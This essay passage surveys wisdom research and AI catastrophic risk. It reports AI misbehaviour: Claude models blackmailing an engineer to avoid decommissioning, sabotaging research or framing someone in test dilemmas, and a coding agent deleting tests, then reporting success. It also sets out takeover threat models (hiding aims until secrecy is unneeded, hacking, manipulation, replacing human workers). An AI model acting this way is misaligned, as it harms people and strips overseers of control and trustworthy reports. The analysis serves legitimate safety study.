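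*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined the results of many studies of how wisdom relates to intelligence, age, personality and well-being. To measure wisdom, some of these studies had raters score people's answers to difficult problems, and others asked people to describe themselves. With both methods, wiser people tended to be more open to new experience and to have greater well-being. The paper's summary of what the two methods had in common does not include intelligence.

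One of the individual studies shows how weak the link with intelligence can be. *How to measure wisdom* compared four measures in 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and 123 who had not been singled out. The first three measures are questionnaires, and the Berlin test uses raters. The correlations were:

| Wisdom measure | Reasoning | Vocabulary | Openness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
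| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Berlin wisdom test | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.01 |

Even the highest correlation with reasoning, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Scores on the Berlin test were unrelated to empathy, so people apparently didn't need to be especially empathetic to give wise answers about a stranger's problems. Scores on the questionnaires did correlate with empathy, but perhaps partly because people who describe themselves favourably on one questionnaire do so on another.

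Knowledge may matter more to wisdom than quick reasoning does. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* found that people who did better on tests of acquired knowledge and skills also reasoned more wisely about conflicts, even after controlling for education and answer length. This fits Aristotle's view that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars.

It is harder to say whether wise people have better ends, because psychologists disagree about whether measures of wisdom should include ends. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with people's values. Benevolence was associated with wisdom on two measures, while three showed no reliable relationship with any value. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that only some psychological models of wisdom include concern for others. In 2019 a group of researchers agreed that wise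 thinking must be morally grounded, but this makes good ends part of the definition of wisdom and so can't show that people who are wise in other respects have them.

These correlations might not hold for machines. Nearly everyone wants food, company and the respect of others, and grows up depending on other people, so a study of humans can't show what greater intelligence would do to a mind that lacked those wants. The studies also cover only the human range of ability. The weak link between reasoning and wisdom is therefore not good evidence against wisdom in a superintelligence either. A system that knew how millions of past decisions had turned out might judge consequences far better than anyone in these studies.

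### What alignment training has shown

Experiments on AI systems provide more direct evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude reads emails revealing that the man about to decommission it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

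Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation. Anthropic also trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such cases. Its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

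Training Claude Sonnet 4 to give advice carried over better. In these examples, the assistant helped a user think through a dilemma, such as how to pursue a reasonable goal that they might reach more easily by breaking a rule. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant itself resisted temptation, and the model also did better in the audits. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

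Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this advice, guided by the relevant part of the constitution. So a model that sometimes resorted to blackmail could already explain how to behave well. Models that chose blackmail often wrote in their reasoning that it might be unethical, then did it anyway. This is close to what Dung describes, where a system's moral understanding does not control its behavior.

But the failures may not mean the model has a settled bad goal. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

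These findings count against the idea that good ends automatically come with capability. The model already knew enough to give good advice, and training on a small set of conversations greatly improved its conduct, though it could hardly have made the model much more intelligent. But the experiments didn't compare more and less capable models that had received the same training, so they can't show how much capability helps. It might help considerably if a more capable model is better at drawing a general lesson from a few examples. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones.

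### Whether to build wisdom in

If wisdom doesn't come automatically, developers could try to add it. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", and proposes a separate layer of an AI system that examines an objective before the rest of the system pursues it. This layer would have to determine how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count and which losses would be irreversible, and it would refer hard cases to people.

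Chang describes a programming agent told to clean up a codebase. It deletes the tests that would have revealed bugs, then reports success. Chang uses such cases to argue against the view that wisdom is just more intelligence, and adds that faults such as sycophancy have persisted as models have become more capable.

The programming example doesn't show this well. An agent that understood what the tests were for, and wanted the software to work, would have kept them, so better judgement about consequences might have been enough. Deciding whose interests to count is different, because more accurate predictions of the flooding won't make the engineer care about the villagers. Chang's case for installing wisdom is therefore much stronger for ends than for judgement about consequences. Chang leaves testing the proposal to later work.

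In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want developers to do more than prevent harm. They worry that a safe system might follow rules narrowly "without being wise or judicious", and suggest cultivating virtues in AI. Because a system that promotes its own idea of a good life could become paternalistic, they would let people and communities choose what it should help them achieve.

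*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom, recommends postponing wise AI until people have good grounds for trusting its insights. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify. In AlphaGo, for instance, a network instantly suggested promising moves but could not explain them, and a search worked through their consequences. The essay prefers a "Peter Singer AI", which would reason from shared moral intuitions in steps that people could check, to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights they would have to take on trust.

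This argument depends on treating wisdom as intuition. A system that was wise in Aristotle's sense could give its reasons. But written reasons wouldn't completely solve the problem, because the system might make them up after deciding, as people often do.

People can also learn to trust a judgement they cannot check, if they have seen how earlier ones turned out. A fire chief who has been right forty times about when a floor will collapse deserves to be obeyed the next time. People can't build up such a record for decisions that come only once, such as whether to hand a country's defences over to a machine. They would have to judge the system's advice by its reasons, and if it was much wiser than they were, they might not be able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

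## What physical skill and wisdom change about catastrophic risk

A machine that ran a country's defences could start a war without physical skill, because the missiles already exist and soldiers or software carry out the orders. Human tyrants have rarely needed physical skill either. Stalin had a stiff left arm from a childhood injury, which did not limit how many people died on his orders.

A superintelligence without physical skill could still cause a catastrophe if it could get people and machines to act for it. People disagree about how easily it could do that and how soon it could manage without human workers. Physical skill matters most to the second question.

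### Six superpowers

In chapter 6 of his 2014 book, Bostrom names six tasks that would be especially useful to a system seeking power. A system that is good enough at one of them has what he calls a superpower. None of the six is a bodily skill, but in each case somebody or something else has to do the physical work:

| Superpower | What the system could gain | Who or what does the physical work |
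|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Control of computers, money and connected machines | The machines it breaks into |
| Social manipulation | Supporters, and access that its makers had refused | The people it persuades |
| Economic productivity | Money for services and influence | Employees and contractors |
| Technology research | New weapons, tools and means of surveillance | Laboratory and factory workers |
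| Strategy | Plans that overcome opposition | Whoever carries them out |
| Improving its own intelligence | In time, the other five | Staff at data centres and chip factories |

Hiring people is the easiest of these to picture. A customer can already rent a warehouse, order machinery and pay a firm to install it without meeting anyone, and the installers don't need to know who the customer is. Hacking is more direct because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to put temporary export controls on the model within days of its release.

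In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system hides its aims while it prepares and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. The scenario assumes that great skill at a task brings success. But a bank may refuse an account to a charming customer who has no passport, and a general may ignore excellent advice from a stranger.

### Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a broader objection in May 2026, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Many people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains. Patel argues that this definition would make the most powerful people the most intelligent, and Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then since physicists do not run the world, the most powerful people plainly don't have the most of it.

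Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because they reward little besides strategic reasoning. Outside games, power depends on getting many people to cooperate, which takes authority and trust. Donald Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, not because he plans better than anyone else. Having many inventors like Richard Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, but Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

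The example of Stalin does not refute a definition like Legg and Hutter's, which compares agents across many environments. Someone who starts a chess game with three queens will probably win, but that does not make them the better player. Stalin's office gave him a similar advantage. A machine would start without any office, though, and Patel is right that brilliance does not automatically make up for this.

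His remark about physicists is less persuasive, because it counts only against the kind of machine that Yudkowsky called book-smarts-in-a-box. Winning trust is surely a domain of interest, so a system that was bad at it would hardly be a superintelligence. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has but doubts that training on tasks such as coding would produce them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replies that one machine could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, given the right training data.

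Patel's own forecast is not very reassuring either. An automated company would get authority over people as any company does, by employing them, and courts would enforce its contracts, so a superintelligence in charge of the most successful companies might never need to outwit anyone.

### Culture and copies

The writer David Chapman points out in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technology began to build up only in the last few thousand years, apparently because culture accumulated and not because people were born cleverer. He therefore questions an argument often used to support the idea of superpowers, that something more intelligent than people should be more powerful than us because we are more intelligent than chimpanzees and far more powerful. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a related distinction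 between what made our species powerful and what makes one individual powerful in a world that already has markets and governments.

Chapman shows that intelligence alone was not enough, but it was still necessary, because chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little. A superintelligence would also not have to start from stone tools if it learned from what people have written, as today's language models do.

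If shared knowledge is what made people powerful, the more worrying comparison is between human society and a large number of cooperating machines. The same commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of copies of a model, identical except for what each is working on, pursuing a common goal in ways that people might not detect. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes many systems that each surpass the top human experts, think 100 times as fast as a person and coordinate very well. Dealing with them would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. At that speed, 10,000 of them would do as much thinking in a year as one person would in a million years.

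Copies of a superintelligence would avoid much of the quarrelling and mistrust that slow human organisations down, but they would also tend to share mistakes. Human societies correct some of their errors because people disagree. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people, and copies with that habit might all approve the same bad plan. Shared mistakes make a failed takeover more likely, but even a failed attempt could kill a great many people.

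### Locks and burglars

Arvind Narayanan, who has criticized Moravec's paradox, and Sayash Kapoor think people confuse *capability* with *power* when they discuss catastrophic risk. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, but its power depends on what people allow it to do. For example, an AI that knew everything a medical researcher knows could not do the researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients.

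The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. It predicts that people and organisations will stay in control even of AI far more advanced than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

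Some limits outside a system hold however capable it is. Concrete, for example, takes weeks to reach its full strength, however clever the builder. But passwords, spending limits and rules that a person must approve every order are also outside the system, and hacking and persuasion are capabilities for getting past them. A system with these capabilities could therefore gain power that nobody had decided to give it.

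Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have strong commercial reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons. Binder expects the pressure against restrictions to be stronger in the case of robots. In Binder's view, if one American state banned automated factories, the builders would move to a neighboring state, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that didn't. This disagreement is about how companies and governments will behave, so testing a machine's abilities couldn't settle it.

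Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest statement of the sceptical view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how trials could become faster. Besides alignment, they recommend many other kinds of defence against the risks, above all resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

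These bottlenecks limit benefits more than harm. A new drug has to be safe, a regulator has to approve it and doctors have to prescribe it, whereas a computer virus only has to work. The bottleneck argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure every disease within a year than to doubt that it could cause a disaster in that time.

### Untested ideas

Like any technology, harmful technology often needs hands-on testing to find out whether it works. Faster thinking can make testing the bottleneck, because it can produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. If a laboratory can test ten compounds a week and a machine suggests a thousand, 990 go untested each week, and the laboratory can't test more without more equipment and staff.

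A superintelligence might need far fewer tests because it chose its ideas so well. But it would probably still need some, and thinking faster would not make the results arrive sooner. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that AIs on current hardware could think 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a seven-month test of a robot's finger would feel like nearly 6,000 years.

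A system without physical skill would be most dangerous in areas that require few new experiments, such as hacking, fraud and politics. To develop a new physical technology, it would have to rely on people in laboratories and factories, and some of them might ask what the work was for.

### Who keeps the power on

A superintelligence running on today's hardware would stop working soon after people stopped maintaining power stations. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses this dependence to define a milestone she finds clearer than AGI. A *self-sufficient AI population* is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

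A self-sufficient population of machines would have to do a great deal of physical work. The machines would have to repair the power grid, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and build data centers for the chips. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

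Until then, AIs that killed everyone would also destroy themselves. This gives a system that needs people a reason to keep them alive, but only those who are useful to it. If a system needed 50 million workers, including the farmers who fed them, it would have no use for the other eight billion people. It wouldn't need the workers to be free, either. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

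The reason also assumes that the system has a long-term goal and good judgement. A system that would complete its goal within days would not need electricity after that, and one with poor judgement might start a war that wrecked the chip factories it relied on. Practical wisdom includes both good judgement about consequences and good ends. Improving a system's judgement without giving it good ends would make it less likely to destroy itself and everyone else by accident, but more likely to succeed if it tried to do something terrible.

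Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system could run every power station through robots, but people still did the work. If they all died, the system might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra does not expect such a gap between what AI could do and what it is doing to last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, because companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can. She expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard the remaining people would be to replace.

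### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly machines could take over physical work. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, published it as a rough research note. In an *industrial explosion*, the physical counterpart of Good's intelligence explosion, robots build factories that build more and better robots. It would start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once, but would need years to make a million robots.

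Forethought divides the process into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives each of them advice from moment to moment. It also reorganises whole factories.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things. Small objects are quicker to make, which is one reason why bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

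The first stage matters most for a system without physical skill, because people could do the physical work for it. Forethought guesses that better workers would double physical output, better organisation would triple it, and former office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten. The gain from better organisation is the easiest to believe, since organising is cognitive work. A worker can learn what to do from advice, but if Stanley and Krakauer are right, they can't get from it the acuity that comes from practice. In trials with models from 2025, AI advice helped novices somewhat with laboratory work, but less than the models' scores on written tests had suggested.

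For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long a fully automated industry would take to double in size. American manufacturers own about $5.40 worth of buildings and equipment for every $2.60 of value they add in a year, so reproducing those assets would take about two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management might reduce that to a year or less. Forethought also calculates that a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, although the cost of building new factories fast would bring the estimate back to about a year. An appendix gives a more cautious estimate of a few years. Even that would be fast compared with the six years that the number of robots in the world last took to double, or with today's economy, whose doubling time Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts at fifteen years.

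Binder reaches a similar figure from the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest one of its methods, so the agreement between the two estimates counts for less than it would if they were independent.

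Growth would then speed up, because industries usually produce more cheaply as they gain experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Taking three as the figure, and one year as the first doubling time, gives this timetable:

| Robots, compared with the start | Time since the start | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
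| 1 | 0 | 1 year |
| 8 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| 64 times | 4 years 6 months | 3 months |
| 512 times | 5 years 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 4,096 times | 5 years 7 months | 3 weeks |

Forethought suggests that the shortest time in which robots could double their numbers is days or weeks, because fruit flies can do it in days and rats in about six weeks. Those animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories to do it. Energy would not limit growth early on. By Forethought's figures, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of one kind of machine or building might slow growth much sooner.

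Growth in the early years would also be slower than the table suggests, because the world has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to build them with. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and overall production to take several years.

This section assumes that AI can control robots well. Binder argues that a system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material and performed surgery by remote control, using quite simple machines. But those people had used their own hands all their lives, and the argument does not show that a system could learn the same control without physical practice.

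Binder has a better reply to doubts about dexterity, arguing that factories need so much of it only because people designed them for human workers. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill if the drill is part of its arm. Industry might therefore run without people long before any robot could button a shirt or play the violin. The physical skill that would make people unnecessary is much narrower than human physical skill, so a system could have it and still fail Holson's tests for humanoid robots.

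### Four cases

Physical skill and good ends can each be present or absent, so a superintelligence could combine them in four ways. Since the orthogonality thesis allows great intelligence to go with bad ends, none of the four can be ruled out by definition:

| Case | Main threat | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Good ends, no physical skill | People follow mistaken advice that they can't check | Officials who can't explain decisions without the system |
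| Good ends, physical skill | The system carries out a mistake before anyone can object | Large projects that begin without human approval |
| Bad ends, no physical skill | The system uses people, money and computers to gain control | Unexplained payments, break-ins, staff who press for looser limits |
| Bad ends, physical skill | The system no longer needs people and may remove them | Mines, power stations and robot factories that run without them |

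A system with good goals can still make mistakes, just as an engineer who cares about the villagers below her dam may misjudge the concrete. If she needs workers to build the dam, one of them may see the problem and refuse to continue. A system with its own robots would not have that protection, so it would need better judgement than a system that could only give advice.

A system that does whatever a government tells it to do has, in effect, the government's ends, which may not be good. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and a system with good ends might also refuse, but obedient robots would not.

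A system with harmful goals and no physical skill would need many human helpers, any of whom might expose it, and people could still cut off its power. But a system with excellent judgement would know this and might behave perfectly until it had robots, so an absence of warning signs would be weak evidence that it was safe. One of the more useful signs would be an effort to stop needing people, for example by steering investment towards automated power stations. Cotra suggests watching for such steps, since a system that tried to take over and do without people would eventually have to become self-sufficient.

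Once a system has physical skill, the signs of what it is doing are much bigger but harder to interpret. Mines and chip factories are difficult to hide. But robots that can build drones can also build houses and hospitals, as Binder says, so the early years of an industrial explosion might look like an economic boom whatever the system's goals were. By the time anyone could tell what those goals were, people might have little left to bargain with.

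A legal threshold based on cognitive tasks alone, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, would cover all four cases. It would also apply early, before the system had robots and while people could still switch it off. But it would stop a system with good ends as readily as one with bad ends, because it would be based only on ability.

Watching only for superintelligence would miss dangers that do not require it. Binder's calculation assumes only AI that can do the work people do, so a country could automate its mines, factories and army with systems that were not superintelligent. If its industry doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times its rival's production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. To notice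 such a lead in time, governments would need to measure something besides intelligence, such as how many power stations, chip factories and robot factories could run for a year with nobody in them.
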